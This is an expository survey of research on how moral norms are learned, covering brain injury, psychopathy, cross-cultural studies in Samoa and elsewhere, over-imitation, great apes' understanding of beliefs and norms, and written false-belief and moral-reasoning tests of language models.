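We can't tell from psychopathy whether a lack of concern came before or after the learning of norms, but we can date a brain injury and so tell whether it came before or after that learning. The relevant area is the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, especially its lower middle part, which helps connect what people know with how they feel about it.

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had injured their prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable families, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse, and punishment had not changed their behaviour. When asked about moral dilemmas, they reasoned like much younger children, mostly about how to avoid trouble. People who suffer similar injuries as adults may also behave badly, but they can usually still explain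 the rules and why people have them.

The obvious interpretation is that people need these emotional responses to learn moral norms, and need them less to remember those norms afterwards. This interpretation is based on two people. People with similar injuries who grew up to be considerate would have been less likely to come to a neurologist's attention. An injury in infancy can also disturb the development of other parts of the brain.

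In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues studied a somewhat larger group, though still only a handful of people. Those injured while growing up were more willing than others to approve of breaking a rule or hurting somebody for their own benefit, while those injured as adults rejected such acts, as most people do. The difference supports the interpretation of the two earlier cases. But the researchers found the same self-serving pattern in people with psychopathy, which doesn't fit well with the idea that psychopathic people judge normally but don't care. Whether they seem to judge normally may depend on the question, because it is easier to agree that theft is wrong than to reject a theft described as one's own and profitable.

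Adult injuries do change some judgments. Moran and colleagues mention patients with this kind of damage who read the same stories as the autistic adults. The patients tended to find failed attempts at harm permissible, apparently because they understood the bad intention but didn't respond to it emotionally. The autistic adults judged failed attempts in the typical way but judged accidents harshly. Because the two groups showed opposite patterns on the same stories, the difficulty of the stories alone can't explain either result. Understanding an intention and being disturbed by it seem to contribute separately to judging an act.

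### Late passing in Samoa

The age at which children reach a capacity may also depend on where they grow up. *Early false-belief understanding in traditional non-Western societies* (Barrett, Broesch and colleagues, 2013) reports that children begin to pass spoken false-belief tasks between ages four and seven, depending on the society. The latest ages come from Samoa, where Mayer and Träuble tested more than 300 children and found no age below eight at which most passed (*Synchrony in the onset of mental state understanding across cultures?*, 2013).

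*Opacity of other minds, empathy and ‘mindreading’ in Samoa* (Mayer, 2012) describes a test of 288 children. One child hid a toy insect under one of three cups and left the room. A Samoan experimenter then suggested playing a trick, a second child moved the toy, and the experimenter asked where the first child would look. Among five-year-olds, 31 per cent answered correctly, compared with 55 per cent of eight-year-olds and 68 per cent of those aged twelve to fourteen.

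Mayer then began to worry about the word *su'e*. It means "look for", but some Samoans translated it as "find", and the child would find the toy where it really was. So he asked another 55 children which cup the child would touch first. Only half of the oldest, who were seven or eight, answered correctly. With the same wording, 17 of 18 German children aged four to six did.

An earlier study, *Synchrony in the onset of mental state reasoning* (2005), found that children in Samoa and four other countries all began to pass at about five. Mayer points out that only 13 of its 18 Samoan five-year-olds passed, which is weaker evidence than the results from the other countries.

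A third experiment casts doubt on the late age in a different way. Adults in Samoa seldom ask children for their opinion and often give them orders, so Mayer and Träuble (2015), in *The weird world of cross-cultural false-belief research*, designed a task around orders. A man pointed to one of two boxes and told the child to bring him the pencil inside. In the false-belief version, somebody had swapped the pencils while he was out. In the true-belief version, he had watched the swap, so he wanted the pencil in the box he pointed to. According to Mayer, 15 of 20 German children and 4 of 21 Samoan children chose the pencil he wanted in the false-belief version. In the true-belief version, all 20 German children did, but only 13 of 19 Samoan children.

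The Samoan children's answers in the true-belief version were not reliably better than guessing. Nobody in that version had a false belief, so trouble understanding false beliefs can't explain this result. Something else about the situation must have confused the children, and it may also have lowered their scores in the false-belief version.

Mayer is cautious about connecting the late passing with the Samoan view that nobody can know what is in another person's depths. On Yap, a Pacific island where people say similar things, 22 of 26 five-year-olds passed a false-belief task. Samoans do guess at one another's thoughts, and one anthropologist suggests they avoid doing so in public because they might have to answer for a wrong guess.

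Samoan children learn a demanding set of norms. Mayer describes an upbringing that puts respect for rank ahead of a child's own wishes and teaches a duty of compassion, *alofa*, that people owe even to strangers. The standard example is that someone who sees an old person carrying a heavy load along a hot road should carry it for them. If Samoan children understand false beliefs late, they presumably learn many of these norms first. But nobody tested the same children on both norms and false beliefs, and Samoan children also had trouble with the true-belief version of the task, so Samoa is weaker evidence of a dissociation than Blair's study of autistic children.

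### How much an intention should count

Adults who understand beliefs well may belong to a community that gives beliefs little weight. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) read short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community. In one story, a man takes another man's bag from a market, either on purpose or because it looks like his own. Other stories involved hitting someone, poisoning a village well and eating forbidden food.

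Overall, the odds of a one-step harsher judgment were five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. The factor was about 20 for theft, seven for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Yet people in all ten societies excused a man who hit somebody in self-defence, or to reach a bucket of water and put out a fire. No society judged a man less harshly because he sincerely believed that hitting weak people was good for them.

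A child who can represent beliefs still has to learn when a mistaken belief counts as an excuse, which depends partly on the community. In some communities, a child who learned to excuse every honest mistake would be applying the local norms badly, yet the experiments with children mostly treat growing attention to intentions as progress towards maturity.

Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that the weight people give to intentions differs less between societies than between situations within each society. In Madagascar, many people think that incest brings failed crops and dead children whether or not the couple knew they were related. The same people readily distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. Intentions are also irrelevant under American law in some cases, such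 as speeding or damage by someone's wild animal. The law can require payment to the victim of an accident without anyone being accused of wickedness, and many societies do the same after a killing.

Barrett and Saxe also suggest that communities may agree that reasonable mistakes excuse people but disagree about which mistakes are reasonable. People who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything into a shared well. The ratings can't resolve this difficulty, which also arises with the powder in the chemical factory. But when researchers first directed people's attention to a character's thoughts, judgments on Yasawa changed more than those of Indo-Fijians or North Americans, which makes it less likely that people on Yasawa can't consider intentions or never do.

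Comparisons between societies also complicate the moral/conventional distinction, which implies that an authority's permission shouldn't soften anyone's judgment of a moral wrong. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found substantial evidence that adults do take such permission into account and condemn wrongs less when they happened far away or long ago. According to Dahl and Srinivasan, most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but they differ over violence in defence of honour or on the orders of an authority.

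### Copying less and sharing differently

Over-imitation is less universal than experiments in Western laboratories suggested. In *Cultural variation in the use of overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu of the Congo Basin*, Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett (2015) showed Aka hunter-gatherers and neighbouring Ngandu farmers how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless actions in the demonstration. Of the Aka children who succeeded, 60 per cent used their own method without imitating the demonstration, compared with 15 per cent of Ngandu children. Aka adults copied far more than Aka children did.

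Aka children grow up to follow the norms of their community, so a strong early tendency to copy useless actions doesn't seem necessary for learning norms. This inference is tentative because the children were tested with one unfamiliar box in an unfamiliar situation, and they may copy more faithfully in a dance or a ritual. The adults' copying suggests that the tendency can develop after much of the learning it is supposed to make possible.

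In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, Bailey House and colleagues (2020) had people in eight societies choose between keeping a reward and sharing it. Adults' choices varied, and what others in their society considered the right choice predicted what they did. The researchers also told children that a particular choice was right or wrong. In all eight societies, children became more responsive to such statements in middle childhood, at about the age when their sharing began to differ between societies.

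This study is some of the better evidence on being moved by norms, because the children gave up something they wanted. It fits the idea that children everywhere develop a similar responsiveness to norms and use it to learn different ones. It can't show that the responsiveness is inherited, since children in all eight societies also hear adults tell them what is right. The study also didn't isolate concern for others, because a child who shares after hearing that sharing is right may care about the other child, the rule, or what the experimenter will think.

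Researchers have tested some groups much more thoroughly than others, and "unknown" in the table means the studies here did not measure it.

| Group | Capacity affected | What they still learn | What they don't learn, or do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic people (very varied) | Understanding false beliefs, or using them in judgment | That hitting is wrong; the moral/conventional distinction | On average, excuse accidents less |
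| Deaf people with late or no access to a shared language | Understanding false beliefs | What others see; how to take part in social life | Judgments of mistakes unknown |
| People with psychopathy | Concern for others | To apply common moral norms on questionnaires | Apparently less moved by norms; more lenient about accidents |
| People with early prefrontal injury (very few cases) | Emotional responses, from childhood | General knowledge and skills | More willing to approve of harm for their own benefit |
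| People with adult prefrontal injury | Emotional responses, after learning norms | Keep their knowledge of norms | More lenient about failed attempts |
| Samoan children | Passing false-belief tasks, at a later age | Presumably norms of rank and compassion | Judgments of mistakes unknown |
| Aka children | Copying useless actions, which they do less | The norms of their community | No known gap |

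## Comparisons with other animals

Everyone in the human groups compared so far grew up in a community with norms, and nearly all had a language. Other animals have no language in the human sense, and researchers disagree about whether any of them have norms. An animal that learned norms without understanding false beliefs, or without copying useless actions, would be particularly informative, because it would suggest that learning norms doesn't require the missing capacity. Psychologists have focused on the great apes, our closest living relatives.

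### What apes expect a mistaken person to do

Apes can't follow the spoken story of Sally and Anne, and they repeatedly failed wordless versions in which they had to choose where to find food. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) instead recorded where apes looked. In one of their films, an ape-like character called King Kong steals a man's stone and hides it in one of two boxes while the man watches. After the man leaves, King Kong moves the stone to the other box and then takes it away altogether. When the man comes back, he reaches towards a point midway between the boxes, and an eye-tracker records which box the ape watching the film looks at first.

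Of the 22 apes that looked at either box, 17 looked first at the one where the man wrongly thought the stone was. In another film, the man searched for King Kong, who had been hiding in one of two haystacks. Of 30 apes, 20 looked first at the haystack the man had reason to choose. That result alone could be due to chance, but the preference was reliable across the 29 apes that saw both films. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans did about equally well.

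Removing the stone, like adding the third box in Fabricius's version of the Maxi story, tests whether the apes merely expected an uninformed man to go wrong. If they did, they would have no reason to prefer one box, since both were now wrong. In a second version of each film, the man saw the first move and missed only the removal, so he should have searched the second hiding place instead of the first. The apes' looks changed accordingly, so they weren't just favouring the first or the last hiding place.

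But the apes could have relied on a rule about behaviour, that people look for things where they last saw them. An ape using this rule would correctly predict where the man would look without understanding that he believed anything. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule could explain the results of every test in which an object changes place.

*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which each ape first spent a few minutes with a cloth barrier. Some apes had an opaque cloth, and others had one that looked identical from a distance but was see-through from close up. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man hid behind such a barrier while someone in a King Kong costume moved an object from one box to another and then took it away. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque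 looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object than at the other box. Because both groups watched the same film, the man's behaviour can't explain the difference.

The film experiment by Kano and colleagues is the best evidence that apes use more than a simple behaviour rule, though it isn't very strong. Of the 47 apes, 17 looked at neither box, and the groups differed only in how long they looked, not in which box they looked at first. The apes could also be using a more elaborate rule, that people search where they last had a clear line of sight to the object, and learning from experience which barriers block the view. Attempts to repeat the infant experiment that the films were modelled on have had mixed results with people, particularly in the version that Kano and colleagues used.

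*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann et al., 2017) reports that apes succeeded on a test that measured how they helped rather than where they looked. Even so, apes may track something simpler than beliefs. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed that people have, from infancy, a quick system that registers where somebody last encountered an object. This system correctly predicts where the person will search after the object is moved, but it can't represent a mistake about what an object is. That limit would matter a great deal for moral judgment. For example, a traveller who takes your suitcase by mistake knows where it is but is wrong about whose it is. Experiments with moved objects don't show whether an ape could understand that kind of mistake.

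### Ignorance and changes of mind

Sometimes it is enough to recognise that a person doesn't know something. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) seated a bonobo opposite a human partner, with three cups between them. A second experimenter hid food under one cup, behind a screen that either blocked the partner's view or had a window the partner could see through. The partner then waited ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was. The odds that the bonobo pointed were about three and a half times as high when the partner hadn't seen where the food was hidden, and the bonobos pointed sooner.

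Only three bonobos took part in the study. Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of them had shown the effect. She had previously found that wild chimpanzees give more warning calls about a snake when their companions don't know it is there. One of the bonobos, Kanzi, had lived in research facilities all his life. National Geographic's *Can bonobos use their imagination?* describes evidence that he could also keep track of pretend objects, but a psychologist who had worked with him wanted to see whether apes with a more typical upbringing could do the same.

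Two simpler explanations could also account for the pointing. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, notes that the bonobos had learned in practice sessions that a partner who saw the hiding would deliver the food even if they didn't point. When the partner hadn't seen it, a bonobo that didn't point got the food only a third of the time. Habits learned this way could produce the whole pattern. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test, which counts against part of this explanation, but the bonobos could have formed the habits before the test began.

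*Informing does not require attributing ignorance* (Royka and Santos, 2025) describes a prisoner in a dungeon who sees a stranger pass the window and bangs on it to point out the key. The prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows and points just in case. Bonobos might also point whenever they have no information about what their partner knows. The paper suggests testing whether bonobos represent ignorance by checking whether they expect an ignorant person to behave in a particular way. For example, they might be surprised if someone who hadn't seen an object being hidden found it on the first try among fifty hiding places.

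If apes do recognise ignorance in others, they have what a child needs to understand the simplest excuse, "he didn't know", but pointing at a cup doesn't show that they would accept it.

Chimpanzees can also change their minds for good reasons. In Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues' *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), chimpanzees chose between containers after one clue about where food was, then received another clue and could choose again. They usually switched only if the new clue was stronger. According to Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, they also abandoned a box whose rattle had suggested food once the experimenter took a stone out of it. But an animal could revise its own beliefs like this without realising that others have beliefs.

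### Copying useless actions

The young chimpanzees that Horner and Whiten tested copied the useless actions with the opaque box but not with the transparent one. They seem to have copied when they lacked information about causes and relied on that information when they had it. If they had omitted the useless actions with both boxes, they might simply have been poor at copying. The result with the opaque box is weaker evidence that they copied the actions themselves, because chimpanzees poke sticks into holes without being shown and may have learned only where to poke.

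*Is Overimitation a Uniquely Human Phenomenon?* (Clay and Tennie, 2018) tested whether children and bonobos would copy gestures with no practical purpose, such as tracing a shape in the air above a box. Children aged three to five readily copied them, but none of the 46 bonobos did. Science News' *When kids imitate others, they're just being human* reports that one bonobo skipped the gestures and tried to pry the box open. The boxes weren't designed to open, partly because frustration might have encouraged copying. Bonobos are unusually sociable apes, and in a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, Tennie concluded that being more socially oriented may not be enough to make an animal learn culture as humans do.

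In both experiments a human demonstrated the actions, so the children watched a member of their own species and the apes did not. An ape might copy a useless gesture more readily from its mother, but this is unlikely to explain all of the difference Clay and Tennie found, because the difference is so large.

Dogs are less closely related to us than apes are, but they live with us. Ludwig Huber and colleagues reported in 2018 that many pet dogs copied a useless action after watching their own caregiver perform it, and in a later experiment dogs copied a caregiver more than a stranger. Dogs therefore over-imitate too, though this may have more to do with attachment than with rules. To test whether a dog thinks the action is required, researchers would need something like Keupp and colleagues' test with children, in which someone else leaves out the action and the learner can object.

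### Punishment, infanticide and custom

If another chimpanzee steals their food, chimpanzees will collapse the table it is on so that the thief can't eat it either. *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* reports that they treat deliberate thieves differently from individuals who did not steal deliberately. In 2012, Katrin Riedl and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees would also punish theft from others. According to *The emergence of human prosociality*, chimpanzees that outranked a thief did not punish it for taking another's food, even when the victim was a relative.

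Riedl's experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees don't readily punish on others' behalf, but it was a harder test than the ones that children pass at three, in which they only had to tell a puppet that it was doing something wrong. Heyes cites evidence that children will give something up to punish others from the age of six. If we used Riedl's test as the standard, we might have to conclude that three-year-olds don't have norms.

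Observations outside the laboratory don't suggest much more enforcement. High-ranking chimpanzees sometimes break up fights between others, but they may do so because a stable group benefits them. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* reports that outsiders intervened in only 14 of 175 observations in the largest observational study to show costly third-party punishment among chimpanzees.

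Attacks on infants seem a more promising place to look for a norm, because adult chimpanzees usually tolerate infants' behaviour. Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues found in 2015 that captive chimpanzees looked longer at films of infanticide than at films of fights between adults, but they may have been surprised rather than disapproving. Wild chimpanzees reportedly protest and intervene in some attacks on infants, but not in all of them. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* includes a record from 2016 of a male who seized and killed a six-day-old infant while three other adult females were in the party, and nobody intervened. A single case can't show that there was no norm, since human bystanders also fail to stop violent men.

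The other main evidence comes from animals that adopt local customs. *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) reviews several examples. Researchers trained some groups of vervet monkeys to prefer blue corn and others to prefer pink. Infants acquired their group's preference, and monkeys that later moved to a group with the opposite preference switched to it, although both colours were available. Chimpanzees that join a new community may adopt the material it uses for tools, even when their old material worked better. One immigrant chimpanzee that adopted a local habit of walking with crossed arms was better integrated than another that didn't.

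These animals conform, sometimes to their own disadvantage, but we generally don't know what would have happened if they hadn't. A monkey might eat pink corn because the others seem to know what is good, even if none of them care what it eats. The case of the chimpanzee who walked with crossed arms is the closest to evidence of a social reward for conforming, but she may have picked up the walk because she was already well accepted.

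### How the answer changes with the definition

*The emergence of human prosociality* argues that a norm has to be binding and general, and finds no evidence that other primates have anything like one. Low-ranking chimpanzees leave a dominant chimpanzee's food alone, but fear of retaliation is enough to explain that. Other researchers treat punishment by uninvolved parties as essential to a norm, because a victim who retaliates may only be defending its own interests.

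Andrews and colleagues define norms more broadly, as patterns of behaviour that members of a community conform to and maintain through social benefits or harms. They accept that this definition includes Mormon crickets, which march in swarms and eat those that fall out of line. They argue that even human norms depend on many different mechanisms. On a crowded escalator, for example, people who want to stand still may have to walk because those behind keep bumping into them, and nobody needs to have a rule in mind. They conclude that researchers should identify the patterns first and then find out what produces them.

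One proposal describes the differences between crickets and people along six graded dimensions: how individuals represent rules, how they understand one another's behaviour, whether they see themselves as acting together, what motivates them, how they teach, and who punishes. Punishment, for instance, ranges from retaliation by the victim, through punishment by bystanders, to courts. Understanding others' behaviour ranges from learned associations, through recognising goals and ignorance, to attributing false beliefs and then beliefs about beliefs. A species, or a single norm, can be high on one dimension and low on another.

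Heyes takes a position between these views. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (Monsó and Moore, 2023) discusses her distinction between complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them, and she replied to their question about animals in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*. She thinks explicit norms need language, but that an animal could have implicit norms if it complied with them because others enforced them. Vervet monkeys would have implicit norms if newcomers switched to the local diet because residents rewarded that choice or punished the alternative, even if the residents didn't intend this effect.

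| What a norm requires | Chimpanzees | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that is binding and general | No good evidence | No good evidence |
| Punishment by uninvolved parties | Absent in Riedl's experiment; rare and disputed elsewhere | Cleaner fish, arguably |
| Compliance because others enforce it | Probably, for rules of rank; unknown for customs | Possible for vervet monkeys' diet, but untested |
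| Any pattern that social rewards or costs maintain | Probably | Mormon crickets and many others |

Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, their clients, but prefer the clients' mucus. When a female cleaner bites a client, the male working with her chases her. Andrews and colleagues consider this the clearest case of third-party punishment in animals. But the bite also affects the male, since the client may swim away and leave him without a meal.

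The broad definition is useful for tracing how norms evolved, but less useful for asking what a learner needs, because a cricket can keep marching without learning which behaviour its community permits. The strict definitions are too narrow. Andrews and colleagues criticise the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm partly because they believe that others think they ought to. Most psychologists think children can't attribute such beliefs until about four and a half, so if every norm worked like this, the three-year-olds who corrected Max would not have been following one. For value learning, it seems better to require that an individual distinguish permitted from forbidden behaviour and respond to others' reactions, and to leave open how much it understands about their minds. Vervet monkeys might meet that standard, but nobody has yet done the test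 Heyes describes.

### What apes' lack of norms can tell us

Even if apes lack both over-imitation and norms in a demanding sense, this would not show that norms depend on over-imitation, because several other differences between apes and children could explain why apes lack both.

Andrews and colleagues found only anecdotal evidence that animals correct one another's mistakes, such as a chimpanzee mother who slowly showed her daughter how to hold a hammer for cracking nuts. Human adults correct children constantly. A child used to being corrected may come to expect that an adult's odd gestures are worth copying and that there are right and wrong ways to do things. Teaching would then lead to both over-imitation and norms, without either producing the other. But teaching alone isn't enough, since meerkats teach their young to handle scorpions.

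Language is another difference, and it affects norms more directly. A chimpanzee can threaten a thief but can't explain that stealing is forbidden even when the owner is away. Schleihauf suggested to Scientific American that giving and asking for reasons is what makes humans special. If explicit norms depend on such talk, apes wouldn't gain them just by having a stronger urge to copy.

Apes may also have few chances to learn from one another because they don't tolerate others close by, especially around food. Comparing closely related species can help separate tolerance from other traits. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* compares Barbary macaques, which are relatively tolerant, with rhesus macaques, which are not. The two species differ in temperament but have similar theory of mind, so greater tolerance doesn't automatically bring a better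 understanding of others. Comparing how they treat newcomers who break with local habits would be more relevant to norms.

Finally, an ape may have a capacity but no reason to use it. Kano and colleagues recall that when chimpanzees could beg from a person in a see-through mask or one in an opaque mask, they did not prefer the person in the see-through mask. Yet when they could steal food from a competitor, they took into account which screen the competitor could see through. The bonobos that ignored Clay and Tennie's gestures may likewise have been able to copy them but seen no reason to.

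Comparing people with each other tests the role of over-imitation more fairly than comparing species, because all the people have language and live with norms. Evidence from Aka children already makes it doubtful that a strong tendency to over-imitate is necessary. Dogs provide some evidence that it isn't sufficient either, at least for norms in the demanding sense of binding rules, since they copy useless actions but have not been shown to enforce such rules.

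If apes can anticipate what a mistaken person will do, that part of theory of mind isn't enough to give a species demanding norms, though it could still be necessary for them. Under the broader definitions of a norm, the behavior of cleaner fish and crickets makes it very unlikely that complying with or enforcing one requires an understanding of false beliefs. This doesn't establish that an animal can be motivated by the norm itself without that understanding. Cleaner fish cheat their clients less when other potential clients are watching, and more when their partner can't see them, so they respond to the consequences of breaking the rule, but there is no sign that the rule itself matters to them.

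## Written tests of language models: belief stories and moral verdicts

Language models learn almost entirely from language, which other animals lack, so researchers can give the models the same false-belief stories that children hear and ask them for moral verdicts. But the models' training text probably includes the classic stories, along with articles that explain the right answers, so a correct answer from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a four-year-old.

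### Belief stories

The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that language models could pass false-belief tasks. For a later version of the study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, to make it harder for models to rely on remembered answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, showed that small alterations could make models fail. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe one of his examples in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In the usual story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 often failed to account for the person being able to see the popcorn. It may have lacked knowledge about transparent bags more than about beliefs. When other researchers stated what such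 changes imply, for instance that people can see through a transparent bag, many of the errors disappeared.

Melanie Sclar and colleagues then automated the search for difficult stories. Their program, ExploreToM, combines simple events, such as people entering a kitchen or salting an apple, into stories and tracks what each character believes. GPT-4o scored as low as 9 per cent on these stories. Because the program searches for stories that models get wrong, this score shows that GPT-4o was unreliable, not that it usually failed.

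Since then, developers have trained "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four of these, including GPT-5 and Claude. All four passed the ordinary Sally-Anne stories. The researchers also wrote new stories with the kinds of alterations Ullman had used, in case the models had been trained on his. Claude got full marks on 10 of the 14 questions about the new stories and no marks on the other four. With reasoning switched off, it got half the available marks.

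In one of the stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected itself. This fits their conclusion that reasoning mainly helps models find answers they could already reach and doesn't give them a new way of thinking about minds.

Reasoning didn't help with every alteration, and all the models did badly on two kinds. Claude's account of one story suggests why. Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it while Adu is out. Because the flower was on the chest and not inside it, Adu should see at a glance that it's gone. In its reasoning summary, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The mistake looks very much like matching a story to a familiar type, though fourteen questions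 are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### What word statistics can teach

Deaf adults in Nicaragua got better at a false-belief task as they learned signs for mental states, which suggests that language helps people understand beliefs. Researchers can use language models to study how much a learner could get from language alone. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 models 192 short passages in which somebody moves an object, either in front of its owner or while the owner is away. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new locations.

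For 14 of the models, these probabilities depended reliably on whether the owner had seen the move. The best model favoured the correct location 74.5 per cent of the time and the average model 56.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People got 82.7 per cent right. A model with ten times as many weights typically scored about eight percentage points higher.

Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models are more likely to choose the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because "thinks" hints that John is wrong. The effect in people was within the range found in the models, so people could have learned this from how others use "thinks". But what John had seen affected people's answers more than any model's, so the word statistics these models learned don't fully explain how people reason about beliefs.

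The experiment by Trott and colleagues doesn't establish a limit on what text can teach. They needed models whose weights anyone can download and inspect, and the ones in their main experiment were small compared with the leading models of 2026. The models also had to respond with the next word. The experiment does show that a learner that has never had to deal with anyone can develop some sensitivity to what others know.

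### Answering a question about a belief and using it

The question "Where does Sally think the marble is?" reveals that Sally's belief matters, which people outside a test have to notice for themselves. Yuling Gu and colleagues designed the SimpleToM test to separate noticing that a belief matters from working out what the belief is. In one of its stories, a can of crisps in a supermarket has gone mouldy inside, and Mary carries the can to the till. A model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or complain, or whether it was reasonable of her to pay. The models were usually right about what Mary knew, but were worse at predicting her behaviour and worse still at judging it.

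Judging whether Mary was reasonable is similar to deciding whether to excuse an honest mistake. A model that recognises her ignorance but still criticises her for paying resembles the five-year-olds who understand that someone made a mistake but punish them anyway. But Mary harms nobody else, so a better comparison would be the stories that Moran and colleagues gave to autistic adults, which varied what a person believed independently of whether somebody died. Researchers would have to write new stories for models, because the originals have been in print for years.

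Using a belief can also mean acting on it. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) had models play a game in which they read about people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. The models then learned who would have to name the contents of one container, with a correct answer earning that person's team a point. Before that person answered, the model could tell someone what was in a container or ask someone, either of which lost half a point, or it could pass and lose nothing. Telling a teammate who has to answer is worthwhile if he was outside when someone swapped the contents of a bag, but it wastes half a point if he already has the right answer.

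Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to choose a move without writing out their reasoning. Some newer ones did about as well as ten human players at tracking what others knew. But without written reasoning, every model did badly at judging whether it knew the answer itself. A player who has left the room should ask a teammate who stayed, because the contents may have changed. The models seemed not to account for this. With written reasoning, the best models matched people on this task too. Ackerman notes that children develop a similar awareness of their own ignorance only after age five.

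Two control experiments help locate the failure. In the first, Ackerman gave six models the same scenarios but asked what the characters knew, and they identified a teammate's false belief 99.7 per cent of the time. When they had to decide whether to correct the teammate, models without written reasoning were right only about 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They often told a teammate what he already believed, perhaps because their training to be helpful made them offer information whether or not anyone needed it. In the second control, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each character knew, and the models chose correctly 97 per cent of the time. They could therefore report a belief when asked about it and use one stated in the prompt, but often couldn't work out a belief and act on it in a single step.

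*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the Sally-Anne task. A model had to give Sally a particular belief, rather than say what she believed, by sending characters in and out of rooms and moving objects at the right moments. Six models attempted 600 tasks, some of which involved beliefs about other people's beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of them and was the only model to outperform the human participants, though its success varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a military base. Both people and models succeeded more often at producing true beliefs than false ones.

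The models also answered questions about finished stories in which the same goals had been met. For false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at answering than at acting, but GPT-5 was about equally good at both. So the gap between the two skills isn't a permanent feature of language models.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a repeated game where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player's expectations. GPT-4.1 earned much less than people did, but about as much when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before each move. GPT-5 earned about as much as people without that prompt, and did better than they did in a version of rock-paper-scissors. So older models often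 needed a reminder to think about the other player, but a model trained to reason before answering did not.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Ordinary readers often prefer a model's moral advice to a person's. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues argue that this preference is evidence of moral performance, not of moral competence, because it doesn't show that the model responded to the morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky's work on language, where competence is the knowledge behind what a speaker says on a particular occasion.

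Haas and colleagues say the main obstacle is that a model's answer may reproduce patterns in the training text without any reasoning about the case, which they call the facsimile problem. A model could give an excellent answer about a famous dilemma because thousands of people have discussed it. They therefore propose adversarial tests, with unfamiliar cases in which the obvious pattern leads to the wrong answer. Their example involves artificial insemination within a family, which creates very odd family relationships, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university.

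One strange case can reveal that a model is imitating, but showing competence takes more, so Haas and colleagues also want researchers to change details of each case systematically. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when the party is added, but not when only the day or the format of the question changes. In one experiment, however, some models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

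The right answer to a moral question isn't always clear, since moral standards vary between cultures. A model can also write from several incompatible moral points of view, so a single answer may reveal little about how it would answer next time. May thinks that current systems lack moral competence but that future ones might have it.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed existing moral tests of language models and found that they concentrate on verdicts at the expense of reasoning. Some tests examine a model's justifications, but *Position* (2026) reports that even these mostly check for things like consistency, without testing whether the reasoning supports the decision.

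### Noticing what matters

A written dilemma usually helps the reader by leaving out irrelevant details, and it may use a word like "steal" that already implies a verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how models would do without this help. They first had six models and some members of the public analyse 12 published cases, then asked 590 people which of two answers was better in various respects. Every model did at least as well as the public, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each case.

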